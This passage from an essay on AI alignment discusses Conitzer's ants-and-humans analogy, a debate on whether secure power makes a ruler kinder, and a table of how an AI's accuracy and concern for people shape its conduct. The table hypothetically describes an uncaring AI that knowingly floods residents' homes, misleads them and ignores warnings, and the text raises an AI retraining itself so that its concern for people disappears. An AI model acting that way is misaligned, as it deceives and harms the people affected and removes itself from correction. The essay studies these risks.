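Asking people helps even less when they can't understand the options. Nobody can give an example of something humans can't conceive of, so Conitzer uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* In it, ants have somehow made humans serve their interests, as people hope to do with superintelligent AI. The humans describe how this might turn out in seven short fictional memoirs.

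In the first case, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, which the ants understand. Then an infectious disease arrives, and the colonies collapse because the ants have no concept of infection and the humans never studied it. In the second, the humans have learned to enjoy killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the ants. This is the satisfaction survey problem again, in a form the ants could not have anticipated or understood afterwards.

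In another memoir, the humans identify a deadly fungus but are only allowed to do things the ants would recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

The last memoir is closest to the case of a caring AI. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It concludes that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Engineers build the spaceships, even though nobody can ask the ants whether they want them.

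The council has enough information and tries hard enough, but Conitzer doubts that its question has an answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would be a very different creature. If the council instead maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants. An AI in the same position could predict everything people do, and there might still be no fact about their wishes for its model to get right.

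The analogy is weaker if AI doesn't end up that far beyond us. Conitzer considers whether people could keep learning, with help from AI, until they understood any decision well enough to contribute. Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that intelligence can't go much further than ours, but sees no reason to be confident that everything important would be within their reach.

The fungus example also shows that the problem doesn't affect every choice. The ants couldn't have understood an antifungal drug, but it isn't hard to guess that they would rather not die of a fungus. An AI could be fairly sure that people want clean water and healthy children, even if nobody could understand how it provided them. It would be much less sure whether people would want something unlike anything they had wanted before.

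### Would secure power make a mildly kind ruler better or worse?

So far, the AI's concern for the crew has stayed the same. In 2026, two writers debated online whether secure power would change how much a ruler cared. Their ruler was a person in sole control of an obedient superintelligence, not an AI with its own power.

The optimist argued that most people wish others more good than ill, and that rulers have done terrible things mainly out of fear, greed and ignorance. Many rulers would have been killed if they had lost power, and their advisers lied to them. A ruler with a superintelligence would have nothing to fear, could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and could learn the truth by asking. Over decades or centuries of safety and criticism, a mildly kind person would probably become kinder. The optimist still put the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10%, because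 the ruler might be a sadist, and admitted to being very uncertain.

The critic replied that rulers have usually treated people worse the more power they had over them. King Leopold II treated Belgians well while his regime in the Congo was horrific, so his character alone can't explain the difference. The optimist blamed the rubber trade, which a ruler with unlimited wealth wouldn't need. The critic also doubted that the ruler would hear the truth, because rulers prefer advisers who agree with them and would want the same from an AI.

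A third person added that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something in their lives has gone wrong. A three-year-old who got everything they asked for, and faced no difficulty they hadn't chosen, probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult. The ruler might someday ask the AI for help to become wiser, but might first ask for some other change that made this impossible. If a is the daily chance of the wise request and b the daily chance of the ruinous one, the chance that the wise one comes first is about:

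a / (a + b)

If a ruinous request is twice as likely on any given day as the ruler becoming wiser, the ruler becomes wiser first only a third of the time, even with centuries to decide.

There is little evidence to settle this, since no one has ever had secure power. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) slightly supports the optimistic view, at least for behavior that doesn't raise a person's own status. Schmid Mast and colleagues cite research in which powerful people paid more attention to negative stereotypes when their position felt threatened, so security might make them fairer. But they also cite research in which people who held power illegitimately were quicker to recognize anger, so a secure ruler might be slower to notice that people were upset.

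The optimist's point about resource use applies well to AI. If finding out what the crew want used up 0.003 units instead of 3, the AI would find out even if it valued a plan that matched their wishes at only 0.016. An AI with enormous resources could therefore keep a good model of people even if it cared about them very little, provided it acted consistently on that concern.

The prediction that a secure ruler would grow kinder applies less well to an AI. It assumes that the ruler already has some kindness that fear has been suppressing, which may be true of people but needn't be true of an AI. The worry about irreversible requests applies more directly, because an AI might retrain itself or design its successors. One bad change could remove its concern for people, and the changed AI would have no reason to restore it.

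### Four combinations of accuracy and concern

Suppose an AI whose hold on power is secure plans to widen the port's shipping channel, which would flood the street where the retired crew live. Its decision would depend on both its model of people and how much it cares about them.

| Model of people | Concern for people | Conduct to expect | If someone warns it about the street |
|---|---|---|---|
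| Accurate | Yes | Foresees the harm, asks the residents what they want and changes the plan unless it values something else more | It already knows |
| Inaccurate | Yes | Floods the street by mistake, or moves the residents somewhere they hate | It stops and checks, if it believes the warning |
| Accurate | No | Floods the street knowingly, and misleads the residents if that is useful | It carries on |
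| Inaccurate | No | Floods the street without noticing who lives there | It carries on |

A caring AI with an inaccurate model of the residents could look the same to them as an indifferent one until somebody warned it. Warnings would protect the residents only if the AI cared, still listened to people and didn't find reasons to disbelieve what they told it.
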